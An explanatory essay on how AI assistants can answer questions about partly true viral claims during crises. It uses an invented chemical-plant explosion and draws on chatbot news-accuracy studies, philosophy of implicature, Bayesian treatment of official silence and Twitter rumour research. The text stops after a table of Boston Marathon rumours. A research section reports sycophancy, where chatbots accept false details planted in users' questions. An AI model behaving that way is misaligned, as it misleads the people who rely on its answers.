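# How AI assistants should answer questions about partly true viral claims during unfolding crises

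## What makes these questions hard, and how an assistant gets its facts

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it, and most can also search the web. Some people use them for news. During a war, disaster or attack, they may paste in a viral post and ask whether it is true, which an assistant often can't answer accurately with a simple yes or no.

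In an invented case, an explosion shakes a chemical plant on the edge of a town at noon. By six in the evening, thousands of people have shared a post saying that the plant exploded, it released a toxic cloud, the tap water is unsafe, and officials are hiding it. The fire service has confirmed the explosion. The toxic cloud is plausible, since the plant handled dangerous chemicals and residents have filmed dark smoke, but nobody has published a measurement of what was in the smoke. Nothing supports the claim about the water. There is no test result, no notice from the water company and no report of illness. The post's author inferred a cover-up only from the fact that officials had not mentioned the water. A resident copies the post into an assistant and asks, "Is this true?"

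### Three difficulties

The post is a partly true claim, meaning a claim with at least one true part that leaves a false or unsupported impression as a whole. Its true part, or true kernel, is the explosion. Even if officials had already answered every question and the assistant had all their statements, it could still go wrong by looking for a single verdict. It could answer "Yes, this is true" because every news site confirms the explosion, leaving the resident to believe that the water is poisoned. It could just as easily answer "No, this is false" because the cover-up claim is baseless, and somebody downwind would leave the windows open.

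Officials have not answered every question after six hours. Official lag is the time between an event and its confirmation or denial by a responsible authority. Even if the post said only "the tap water is unsafe" and the assistant had a perfect search tool, it would find nothing from the water company, because the laboratory has not finished its tests. An assistant that treats missing confirmation as disproof will tell the resident that the water is safe. Nobody knows that yet, so the answer would be as unsupported as the post's claim that the water is unsafe.

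The remaining difficulty is the knowledge cutoff, the date a model's training data ends. Even if the post said only "the plant exploded", which is true and confirmed by the fire service, a model with a cutoff months before the explosion would have no record of it. An assistant answering from that model alone may reply that no such explosion took place and that the post looks like a hoax.

A real question combines all of these problems, and fixing one can make another worse. Training an assistant never to deny recent events makes it more likely to accept whatever a post alleges. If the developer instead trains it to require official confirmation, it will reject true claims in the first hours of every crisis.

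### Common forms of partly true claim

The chemical plant post mixes confirmed and unconfirmed statements in one sentence. Other partly true claims are structured differently, and the error is in a different place. The examples below are also invented.

| Form | Example | What misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Real event, wrong image | A post about the explosion carries a video of a fireball | Somebody filmed the fireball at a refinery abroad, years ago |
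| Real image, wrong caption | A photograph shows workers in protective suits at the town reservoir, with the caption "They found poison" | The workers were taking routine samples |
| True figure without its context | "Forty people went to hospital after the blast" | Thirty-eight of them went home within the hour |
| Early report since revised | "Twelve dead at the plant" | The fire service gave that number at one o'clock and corrected it to three at four |
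| True event, unsupported cause | "Saboteurs blew up the plant" | The plant did blow up, but no investigator has reported on why |

An assistant that checks only the words of a post will pass the one with the old video, because its words are accurate. The hospital figure is also accurate, but the post has omitted context, a missing fact that would change what a reader concludes from a true statement. The assistant has to look beyond the post to find it. The death toll is hard to check because pages with the old number stay online and still look like good sources. There may be no evidence for or against the claim about saboteurs for months.

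### From question to answer

An assistant produces a reply in several steps, and an error at any of them can make the reply wrong. The fullest evidence on where these errors occur comes from Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over fourteen days in February 2026, they put 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories to six chatbots (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o mini). Three AI models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause, using a majority vote. All three agreed on only 54.5% of the cases, so the shares below are rough.

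An assistant first draws on its training, which leaves it with a fixed store of patterns from text. For the chemical plant, that store might include the owner's name, the chemicals on site and an accident ten years ago, but nothing about this afternoon's events. The model can still make a good guess, and the guess will read just like knowledge. When Suzgun and colleagues tested models on US and Canadian news with web search on, the models chose the right option 89% to 97% of the time. With search off, they still scored 51% to 61%, where blind guessing among five options would give 20%. The researchers' explanation is that many news questions concern a new development in a familiar story, so a model can often infer the likely answer. A model could similarly infer that a burning chemical plant gives off toxic smoke, which is a reasonable guess but not a report of what happened in this town.

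The next step is the search decision, in which the system chooses whether to search or answer from memory. Live search uses computing power and makes the user wait, so platforms do not run one for every question. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University reported in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) that an automated routing system weighs signals in the question and its context to decide which tools to use, and that the companies do not disclose how. If the routing system wrongly treats the training data as sufficient, the user gets outdated facts, stated confidently. That appears to be why ChatGPT denied the US capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, hours after it happened. Two days later it searched and answered the same question correctly, and a retrained model is an unlikely explanation for so quick a change.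 The wording of a question can also matter. "Is the tap water in this town safe to drink?" looks like a question with a settled answer, so a router might well leave it to memory. Adding "after today's explosion" gives the system a much stronger cue to search.

If the system does search, the next step is retrieval, which means fetching web pages or other documents for the model to answer from. The software turns the question into search terms, a search engine returns pages, and their text goes into the model's input alongside the question. The largest single cause of error in the February test, at 38.8%, was that the search returned nothing relevant or too little. These failures clustered around very local details and the names of particular people and places. A question about one town's water supply six hours after an accident consists almost entirely of such details. Suzgun and colleagues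 also point out that search engines index the BBC well, so their test was fairly easy.

Then the assistant has to choose among its sources. Another 32.7% of the errors came from answers based on a page about the right subject but with the wrong details. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the models found English pages that gave 10% to 12%, and their answers matched those pages. In the plant case, such a page could be one about the accident ten years ago, or the one o'clock bulletin that reported twelve dead. The assistant may also be unable to access some of the most useful pages. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, and three of the six chatbots cited it in fewer than 1% of their answers, which the researchers attribute partly to legal compliance. An assistant that can't access an outlet's pages has to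 work from other outlets' accounts.

Finally, the model combines the question, the retrieved text and its own memory into a reply. In 8.2% of the errors, the model overrode what it had retrieved with its reasoning or prior beliefs. In 4.5% it attributed a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place, in 3.3% it misread a correct source, and in 1.5% it dropped or misapplied a qualifier, such as the difference between a proposed law and an enacted one. (Confused dates and badly formatted answers make up the rest.) The test's multiple-choice format keeps these shares small, because a model that only has to pick an option has few chances to lose a qualifier. It has many more when it has to explain a four-part rumour in a paragraph, where a little shortening can turn "the company is testing the water for contamination" into "the company has found contamination".

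### Words for handling uncertainty

A question can also mislead an assistant if it contains a false premise, an untrue assumption built into the question. If the resident asks "Why are officials hiding the contamination?", the question assumes that the water is contaminated and that officials know it. Neither assumption has any support, and if either proves untrue, the question had a false premise. Such questions are dangerous because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user believes or assumes. Sycophancy is best known from conversation, where a model defers to a user's opinions, but Suzgun and colleagues describe a version in search, where the model treats the user's account of events as fact and then looks for material that fits it. They altered one detail in each of 100 questions per model. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro, the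 best of four models at spotting the changes, accepted it 20% of the time. The researchers designed these questions as traps and tested only in English, so the figures show that the weakness exists but are little guide to how often ordinary users run into it.

Abstention means declining to give a verdict because the evidence is insufficient. The altered questions came with an extra option, "Insufficient information to answer", which made it possible to score abstention. In conversation, an assistant can abstain on one point and still answer others, for example by confirming the explosion but giving no verdict on the water.

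A hedge is wording that signals uncertainty, and it can apply to one part of a claim or to the whole answer. "The water company has not published any test results yet" hedges one part, so the resident learns what information is missing. "The situation is developing and some details may be inaccurate" casts equal doubt on everything, including the confirmed explosion, and gives the resident almost no new information.

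The usefulness of hedges depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. If an assistant gives a hundred different claims an 80% chance of being true, about eighty should turn out to be true. If ninety-five do, it was underconfident, and if fifty do, it was overconfident. To judge calibration, someone has to go back over a large number of answers and find out which claims were true.

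### How many people ask

Only a minority of US adults get news from AI assistants, but the share is growing. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% got news from chatbots at least sometimes in an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 65% never do, and 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. *News Platform Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026) gives a sample of 5,166 adults for a Pew survey conducted on the same dates.

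International figures are somewhat lower, partly because the surveys measure weekly use. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its yearly Digital News Report (2026). The report's chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), puts weekly use for news at 10%, up from 7% in 2025, with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. The trade publication Press Gazette noted that the same report found no rise in Britain or the United States. This seems inconsistent with Pew's American figure, though the different questions may account for some of the gap. In a separate survey, Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) reported that 9% of people across six countries use AI for news, up from 3% in 2024, while 38% had used it in the past week to get information of some kind.

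None of these surveys counts people who ask an assistant whether a post about a crisis is true. The nearest figure is from the Reuters Institute, which found that 33% of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess the reliability of a news source. Since about a tenth of people use chatbots for news, that is roughly three people in a hundred. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Simon found that 72% of people who use AI for news trust the answers, but 57% of the Americans in Haner's report who ever get news this way said they see inaccurate information at least sometimes.

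When news breaks, hardly anyone turns to a chatbot first. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 28% of Americans said they look first to a search engine and 19% to social media. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* puts the share for chatbots at 1%. But search engines now show AI answers too. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to check whether a story is true. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across these summaries at least sometimes. Many more people may therefore see an AI answer about a crisis in search results than in a chatbot.

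The Reuters Institute found that Google disables AI summaries for certain news searches, particularly on breaking or developing stories, and shows links to news reports instead. Searches for background on the same events still produce a summary. So someone who types "chemical plant explosion" would probably get links to news reports. But a search for "can a chemical explosion contaminate tap water" might return a general AI summary of how contamination happens, without any information about this plant or this town's water.

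## What a good answer has to do

A general summary of how explosions contaminate water could be accurate in every sentence and still mislead a resident who searches because of an explosion nearby. She may well take it as a sign that the local water has been contaminated. An assistant therefore has to consider what a reader will conclude from its answer, as well as whether each sentence is true.

### How true statements mislead

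The standard account of how a true statement can mislead comes from the philosophy of language. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) separated what a speaker says from what the speaker implies by saying it, which he called an implicature. In one of his examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by tells him that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but the remark would be useless if he knew it was shut, so the driver assumes that it is open, or at least may be. If the passer-by does know that it is shut, he has misled the driver into a wasted walk by saying something true.

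The driver can work this out because he assumes the passer-by is cooperating. Grice listed maxims that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to follow, including to give as much information as the conversation needs and to say only what you have adequate evidence for. These two often clash during a crisis. The resident needs to know whether the water is safe, but nobody has the evidence to tell her. In Grice's milder example, someone planning a trip asks where a friend lives, hears "Somewhere in the South of France", and concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town. Similarly, if an assistant is vague about the whole post, the resident will conclude that it doesn't know whether the plant exploded, even though it does know.

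People can also draw conclusions from what an answer leaves out. Swanson (2016) argues in *Omissive Implicature* that when a speaker conspicuously does not say something, listeners infer that the speaker lacked sufficient reason to say it. Their next inference depends on how much they think the speaker knows. If the assistant confirms the explosion but never mentions the water, a resident who thinks it has all the facts will decide that the water is fine, while her neighbour, who thinks it knows very little, will decide that it has no information about the water.

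Hedges can also mislead by sounding like admissions. Swanson describes an interviewer asking a US Steel spokesperson whether convict labourers were buried on a certain site. The spokesperson replied, "Possibly, quite possibly," but added that he was unable to say that they were. Swanson reads this as a concession that the graves were there, because the circumstantial evidence was overwhelming and the spokesperson never said they might not be. A resident who reads "It is possible that the water is contaminated" could likewise take it as a guarded admission, when the assistant simply had not ruled out contamination.

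A speaker can usually cancel an implicature by adding a few words. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party and she answers, "I have to work." He will take that as a no unless she adds that she might be able to leave early. In the plant case, adding "Nobody has published a test of the water" keeps readers from assuming either that the water is safe or that it is poisoned.

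The words an answer needs depend on the question. Stokke's *Lying and Misleading in Discourse* shows that the same sentence can be a lie in reply to one question and merely misleading in reply to another. In one example, Doris insulted her boss, Sean, at a party, but they stayed friends and she lost her job later because of cutbacks. "She insulted Sean at a party" is a lie in reply to a question about why she lost her job, but true and misleading in reply to a question about how she gets on with Sean. Similarly, "The water company has issued no warning" fully answers "Has the company issued a warning?", but in reply to "Is the water safe to drink?" it suggests that the water is safe, which nobody can support.

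The law sometimes allows speakers to mislead people with true statements. Stokke recounts the case of Samuel Bronston, whom a lawyer asked at a bankruptcy hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one for about six months, but didn't mention that he had also had a large personal account. The US Supreme Court decided that a merely misleading statement is not perjury. A lawyer can ask a follow-up question, but a resident reading an assistant's answer during a crisis may not realise that she needs to.

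The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues that misleading people is not, in general, morally better than lying to them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, a review of her book, gives the main objection that listeners are responsible for the inferences they draw, so someone who misleads them is only partly to blame for their false beliefs. Saul replies that a mugger is no less guilty if the victim carelessly walked through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet. The reviewer isn't fully convinced, because a person can be mugged without doing anything, whereas a misled listener has to form the false belief herself. That difference matters little in the plant case, because the resident draws the inference any ordinary reader would, and she runs the same risk whether she drinks the water because of a false sentence or a misleading true one.

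Definitions of dishonesty are hard to apply to an assistant. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, notes that most philosophers require deception to be intentional, including the half-truth, which uses a true statement as its evidence. Whether a language model intends anything is disputed. A more practical test is whether the evidence supports what a reasonable reader would conclude from the answer.

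### Why one verdict fails

The plant post contains four claims, about the explosion, the toxic cloud, the water and the cover-up. Strictly speaking, the post is true only if all four are, so it can't be more likely to be true than its least likely claim. "False" is therefore very probably the right verdict on the whole post. But the resident learns from that verdict only that at least one claim is wrong, and she needs to know which ones.

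"Half true" is no better, because it could mean that the smoke is toxic and the water is clean, or that the smoke is harmless and the water is poisoned. She should close her windows in the first case and avoid the tap in the second.

Professional fact-checkers also sometimes give a single rating to a statement that contains several claims. In *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, Nieminen and Sankari (2021) examined a random sample of 858 checks by PolitiFact, a large American fact-checking organisation, and found this in 279 of them (33%). A reader might then apply the single rating to each claim. Nieminen and Sankari argue that if a politician calls an opponent an ex-convict and an immigrant, there should be two checks and two ratings.

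Splitting a statement can remove context, however. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticise fact-checkers for treating several facts as one, but Nieminen and Sankari report that Uscinski and Butler also think this is sometimes necessary, because the parts give each other context. Suppose somebody compares the average salaries of politicians and teachers, and both figures are accurate but not comparable. Checking each figure separately would find nothing wrong. Nieminen and Sankari solve this by rating the comparison as a claim of its own.

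The same approach works when a post omits context, as in the one about forty people going to hospital. Every part of that post is true, but it implies that all forty were badly hurt. An assistant should state that implication and respond to it by adding that most of them soon went home. It should also clarify vague words. Nieminen and Sankari found that 92 of the PolitiFact checks dealt with claims that nobody could check in practice, such as predictions and vague statements. "Toxic cloud" is nearly as vague, since most smoke is harmful to somebody standing close enough. The assistant should address whether the smoke is dangerous where people are breathing it.

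Fact-checkers also disagree most about middle ratings. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with another American service, Fact Checker. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the range of "Half True" or "Mostly False". *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) found only one conflict between PolitiFact and the fact-checking site Snopes in 749 matching claims. But its researchers counted conflicts after adjusting for minor differences in rating, which probably removed many disagreements of the kind Lim found.

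### What official silence is worth

By 6 p.m. the water company has said nothing. Some people will take its silence as reassurance and others as proof of a cover-up. How much the silence should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the company would be to stay silent if the water were contaminated, compared with if it were clean.

All the numbers that follow are invented. Imagine 10,000 accidents like this one, and suppose that 5% of them contaminate the local water. That makes 500 towns with contaminated water and 9,500 with clean water. Six hours after the accident, there is still no official notice in 60% of the contaminated towns, because tests take time. There is none in 98% of the clean towns either. (In the other 2%, the company has issued a notice as a precaution.) So 300 contaminated towns and 9,310 clean ones have heard nothing. A resident of a silent town lives in one of those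 9,610, and her chance of having contaminated water is 300 in 9,610, or about 3.1%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.030 ÷ 0.961 ≈ 3.1%

Six hours without a notice lowers the probability of contamination only slightly, from 5% to 3.1%. Suppose that by hour 48 the laboratories have finished and only 5% of the contaminated towns still have no notice. Then 25 of the 9,335 towns without a notice are contaminated, or about 0.3%, so the lack of a notice is now strong evidence that the water is clean. The real figures would depend on how long officials take to issue notices, which varies from one crisis to another.

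This goes against the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that the saying is wrong whenever somebody has looked for evidence that would be more likely to turn up if the claim were true. For example, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is some evidence that no bear has visited. Stephens adds that the argument doesn't show how strong the evidence is. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) similarly treats textbook examples of this reasoning as weak rather than unsound. At hour 6, "there is no warning, so the water is probably clean" is that kind of argument.

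Stephens also insists that somebody has to look. If nobody checks the snow, the lack of a reported track is not evidence. An assistant that answers from memory has not looked, so for its user the probability stays at 5%. A poor search helps only a little. Suppose that at hour 48 the assistant's search misses half of the existing notices. It will find nothing in 52.5% of the contaminated towns and 99% of the clean ones, so the probability will be 2.7% instead of 0.3%. This is a realistic worry, given how often searches for local details failed in the test by Suzgun and colleagues. An assistant can often support only the statement "I found no notice", not "there is no notice".

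### From probability to advice

At hour 6 the claim about the water is about 97% likely to be false. The resident should still drink bottled water.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that drinking contaminated water would do her 100 units of harm, and that the money and trouble of buying bottled water equal 1 unit on the same scale. The expected harm from drinking tap water is 100 times the probability of contamination, so bottled water is worth buying whenever that probability is above 1%.

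| What the assistant knows | Probability of contamination | Expected cost of tap water | Buy bottled water, at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it has not searched | 5% | 5 | Yes |
| No notice exists at hour 6 | 3.1% | 3.1 | Yes |
| No notice exists at hour 48 | 0.3% | 0.3 | No |
| At hour 48, a search that misses half of all notices found none | 2.7% | 2.7 | Yes |

An assistant that treats the verdict on a claim and the advice to the resident as one question will get one of them wrong. It may reason that the rumour that the water is contaminated is probably false and tell her to drink it. Or it may recommend bottled water and leave her thinking the rumour is true, because people don't normally recommend precautions unless they think there is a danger. The assistant should recommend bottled water and explain that it is an inexpensive precaution until the tests are finished,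 and that there is no sign of contamination.

The right decision also differs between people. For a household with a baby, contaminated water might do 500 units of harm, which lowers the threshold to 0.2%, and bottled water would still be worth buying at hour 48. If the shops have sold out and the nearest bottles are an hour's drive away, the precaution might cost 5 units, and the trip would not be worthwhile even at hour 6. Closing the windows against the smoke takes almost no effort, so it makes sense even at a very low probability.

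The starting estimate of 5% is the least reliable number here. If it were 20%, the probability would be about 13% at hour 6 and 1.3% at hour 48, and bottled water would be worth buying both times. A water engineer who knew where the plant's drains run might be able to estimate the starting probability. An assistant usually can't, so it shouldn't give the resident a figure such as 3.1%, which would look like a measurement. It can say instead that contamination seems unlikely, that nobody has ruled it out and that bottled water is cheap.

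### The answer written out

A good answer to the resident needs to confirm the explosion, or she may doubt the one thing that is certain. It has to name the claims that have no support, since otherwise the confirmed part will lend them credibility. It should identify what nobody knows yet, so that she does not read missing evidence as a clean test. Because silence means more at hour 48 than at hour 6, the answer needs a time, and it should name the evidence that would settle the matter so that she knows what to look for. If there is a safe and cheap action, she should hear about it without having to ask. All of this fits in a short reply:

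> The post is only partly true. The fire service has confirmed the explosion, but as of 6 p.m. I can find no evidence that the tap water is unsafe, such as a test result, an official notice or a report of illness. I can't find a test showing that it is safe either, so bottled water for drinking and cooking is a sensible precaution until the water company publishes results. Boiling doesn't remove most chemicals. The smoke could be harmful, because the plant handled dangerous chemicals, but nobody has published measurements. If you are nearby, it's safer to stay indoors with the windows closed unless the emergency services tell you otherwise. I found nothing to support the claim of a cover-up. The post's only argument is that officials haven't mentioned the water, but they may not have results yet.

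A flat denial is shorter and sounds more confident:

> This claim is false. There is no evidence that the tap water is contaminated, and officials have not reported any danger to the public. Misinformation often spreads after accidents like this one.

The second sentence might be literally accurate, but a reader will assume someone has tested the water and found it clean. "This claim is false" also denies the smoke, for which there is some evidence, and even the explosion. If the tests show contamination at midnight, the assistant will have told the resident to ignore a true warning.

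The blanket hedge contains no false statement at all:

> Reports about this incident are still emerging, and some details may be wrong. I suggest being cautious about claims on social media and checking with local authorities for the latest information.

But the assistant has withheld what it knows about the explosion and the water. It also sends the resident to the local authorities, even though she asked the assistant because they had said nothing.

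### Whether to wait for officials

Some developers might prefer, with good reason, an assistant that reports only what officials have confirmed. The water company can test samples, while the assistant has only text. In the first hours, much of that text may come from the same few posts, so ten pages that repeat a rumour may amount to a single piece of evidence. False alarms also do harm, because people buy up the bottled water and may ignore the next warning. And a popular assistant can repeat one mistake to thousands of people.

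But the resident has to drink something while she waits. In the invented numbers, drinking from the tap until officials speak has an expected loss of 3.1 units at hour 6, against 1 unit for the precaution. A supporter of waiting might suggest that the assistant deny nothing and call everything except the explosion "unconfirmed", which would be honest but would treat the smoke, which residents have filmed, the same as the cover-up, which has no evidence behind it. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, argue that under certain conditions the lack of any good argument for a claim is itself an argument against it. If officials really were suppressing a test result, a post accusing them of it might be expected to mention a leaked document or a named witness, and this post mentions neither.

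The assistant should defer to officials on some matters but not on others. Only the water company or another laboratory can establish what is in the water, so the assistant should not call contamination confirmed before one of them does. It should also not contradict emergency instructions. If the fire service has told people to stay indoors, an assistant that advises them to drive away could get somebody killed. The assistant can still describe other evidence, with its source, or suggest an easy precaution that is compatible with the official advice.

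### When officials are a party to the dispute

Waiting for officials makes less sense when they have something to lose. For example, an army may be accused of bombing a hospital, or the ministry investigating an explosion may have approved the plant's safety plan.

In Stephens's example, a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin. Clean snow is then equally likely whether or not a bear came, so it is no longer evidence either way. Similarly, if a water company hides bad results, the lack of a notice is only weak evidence that the water is safe. If 95% of contaminated towns still had no notice at hour 48 because their companies suppressed results, the probability of contamination would be 4.9%, barely below the initial 5%. A resident who distrusts the company therefore has good reason to keep buying bottled water, but she still has no evidence that the water is contaminated,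 because the company's silence hasn't raised that probability.

Silence can sometimes raise the probability that a claim is true. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) describes a source that knows the answer, wants to deny the claim, and would face consequences for lying. If someone asks such a source directly and gets no reply, the most likely explanation is that the source could not honestly deny the claim. Suppose a spokesperson would dodge the question in 90% of contaminated towns but only 30% of clean ones. One dodged question would then raise the probability of contamination from 5% to about 14%.

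People seem to reason this way without any training in probability. Young and colleagues gave 325 British participants eight dialogues in which a politician from an invented country ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Participants leaned towards the answer the politician would not have wanted to give. They leaned further when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member, and when the question came in parliament, where lying was illegal. The researchers' model accounted for 98% of the variation between the average answers to the eight dialogues.

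This suggests that the author of the plant post may have reasoned normally from a false assumption, that officials already know what is in the water. A source that knows nothing also stays silent, and in the researchers' model that possibility weakens the inference from silence. An assistant should therefore address the assumption. If the company has announced that it expects its first results tomorrow morning, saying so would answer the suspicion better than general advice to trust official sources.

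Denials need similar care. In the model of Young and colleagues, a strongly biased source that faces no penalty for lying will deny the claim whatever it believes, so its denial is not evidence. A denial is stronger evidence if it is made under oath or in a published test report that others can check. If an army denies bombing a hospital, the assistant should report the denial, add that the army is the accused party, and look for evidence from people with no stake in the answer. The accusers also have a stake, so their word can't settle the question either. If independent footage shows that a strike hit the hospital, the assistant can confirm the strike while leaving open who was responsible.

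### How much to say, and how plainly

A frightened person may read only the first line of an answer, which is an argument for short verdicts. Most fact-checkers seem to agree. According to the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *World of trade-offs*, 70% of 188 fact-checking outlets use rating scales. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, describes its ratings as part of a "layered approach", in which hurried readers can take the rating and others can go on to the analysis. But Daniel Dale, a CNN fact-checker, prefers a summary written for each case, and the journalism institute Poynter (2017) warned that readers can end up paying attention only to the ratings.

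A fixed scale also causes trouble when nobody knows whether a claim is true. When the Reynolds Journalism Institute asked whether PolitiFact might add a rating for claims that cannot be proven, PolitiFact reporter Jon Greenberg said that changing the scale would be "a big deal". Many claims made during a crisis would need that rating.

An assistant doesn't need a rating scale, because it can write a new first sentence for each answer. "Only partly: the explosion is real, but there is no evidence that the water is unsafe" is nearly as quick to read as "half true", and it separates the true part from the unsupported one. If the resident asks only whether the plant exploded, "yes" is enough. If a post makes twelve allegations, addressing each one separately could make the answer too long, so the assistant should start with those that affect somebody's safety and group the rest. Only experiments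 can show how much of such an answer people take in.

An assistant that gives no verdict and only summarises what each side says, as some would prefer, can suggest an open dispute with evidence on each side. "Some residents believe the water is unsafe. Officials have not commented" gives that impression, even though both sentences are true. The best defence of neutrality comes from critics of fact-checking such as Uscinski and Butler, who object that fact-checkers treat political facts as unambiguous when people can reasonably interpret them in different ways. Amazeen (2015) answered in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that their argument rested on flawed premises, partly because they had drawn examples from outlets that don't check facts regularly. Uscinski (2015) replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* that Amazeen had ignored the difference between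 verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes.

Whether evidence can settle a question is a reasonable guide to when an assistant should be neutral. A laboratory can measure what is in the water, so the assistant should openly correct an unsupported claim about it. Informed people may disagree about whether years of weak regulation caused the explosion, even after an investigation, so the assistant should attribute each view to whoever holds it.

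An assistant can correct a claim without accusing anyone of lying. Nieminen and Sankari's criteria for good fact-checking include not calling anyone a liar without evidence of an intention to deceive, and whoever wrote the plant post may believe every word of it. The strength of the correction should match the evidence. At hour 6 the assistant can say only "I can find no evidence that the water is unsafe". If the company publishes clean test results on the second day, the assistant should tell the resident plainly that the tests found no contamination and drop the advice about bottled water. If it kept hedging, she would reasonably conclude that there was still some doubt.

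## How rumours and official facts developed in past crises

The value of official silence as evidence depends on how long officials usually take to speak. The delays in the water company example were invented, but researchers have measured real delays on Twitter (now X), where they could see when a rumour first appeared and when someone confirmed or refuted it.

### How long rumours stay open

Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, followed nine news events from 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting in Paris, the Sydney café siege and the Germanwings plane crash. They define a rumour as a circulating story that is credible but hard to verify, so it can turn out to be true. Journalists on the team identified rumours in heavily retweeted posts. Once the facts had emerged, they marked each rumour as true,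 false or still unverified and looked for the tweet that settled it.

The researchers then analysed a random sample of 330 threads, each consisting of a tweet that carried a rumour and the replies to it. The rumour was true in 159 threads, false in 68, and remained unresolved in 103. The median true rumour took about two hours to resolve, and the median false one took more than 14. The researchers say false rumours took longer because it is harder to prove a statement wrong than to prove it right.

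In the first hours of a crisis, then, an assistant will mostly face claims that nobody has confirmed or disproved. If it waits for someone to do so, it may have nothing to say about a false rumour for most of a day, and nearly a third of these threads were never resolved.

An unresolved rumour also becomes less likely to be true as it ages, because true rumours typically take two hours to resolve and false ones take 14. In a hypothetical set of 100 rumours, 70 are true and 30 are false, which is roughly the mix among the threads that did resolve. After two hours, half of the true ones have been confirmed and, we can assume, none of the false ones have been debunked. That leaves 35 true and 30 false, so an unresolved rumour has a 54% chance of being true. If 7 true and 20 false ones are still unresolved after ten hours, the chance falls to 26%. As with the water tests, this works only for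 claims that somebody could have confirmed by then.

These timings are rough. The journalists found a tweet that settled the rumour for only 129 of the 227 threads that proved true or false, and many of those threads were about the same few dozen stories. The delays were measured from the first tweet rather than from the event, and the settling tweet did not have to come from an authority, so they only approximate how long officials took to settle a rumour. The sample also leaves out rumours that few people shared. The journalists sorted true from false with hindsight that readers at the time lacked.

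### Why the crowd is a poor guide

While a rumour was unresolved, users tended to support it whether or not it later proved true. Zubiaga and colleagues scored each rumour by weighing supporting tweets against those that denied it or asked for more information, so a positive score meant that support was stronger. The median score was 0.156 for true rumours and 0.067 for false ones. Neither confidence nor evidence was a better guide to the truth. In the median false rumour, 62% of the tweets that took a position sounded certain, compared with 58% in the median true one. The share of these tweets that offered evidence, such as a link, picture or quotation, was 89% in the median false rumour and 85% in the median true one.

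An assistant that counts supporters on social media, or trusts posts that sound certain and include a link, will therefore learn little about which rumours are true. Popularity could even mislead it, because early tweets supporting an unresolved rumour got the most retweets and tweets denying one got the fewest.

One explanation for this behaviour is that rumours are a form of collective sense-making. People in a crisis need to know what is happening before anyone can tell them, so they pool what they have seen and heard, guess at the rest, and pass the result on for others to confirm or correct. Starbird (2016) identifies anxiety and uncertainty as the preconditions for rumours, and both are high after a disaster. In the 1940s, the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that the amount of rumour depends on the importance of the subject multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence. By this formula,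 an important question with a clear answer should produce few rumours.

Allport also tested whether an official statement could reduce belief in a rumour. As Zubiaga and colleagues recount, 69% of a group of students believed that American losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the government had said. Five days later, after President Roosevelt addressed the subject, 46% of a similar group believed it. The comparison shows that an official can change minds, but not whether the official figure was right.

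If this account is correct, someone who asks an assistant about a viral post is usually trying to work out what happened, and a lecture about misinformation won't help. Telling them which parts are settled reduces the ambiguity that keeps the rumour going.

### Three rumours from Boston

On 15 April 2013, two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people. Starbird, Maddock and colleagues collected about 10.6 million tweets over the next six days. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (2014) examines three rumours from these tweets that proved false and classifies the tweets about each as misinformation, correction or other.

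| Rumour | Tweets spreading it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| The US government staged or carried out the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| Sunil Tripathi, a missing student, was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

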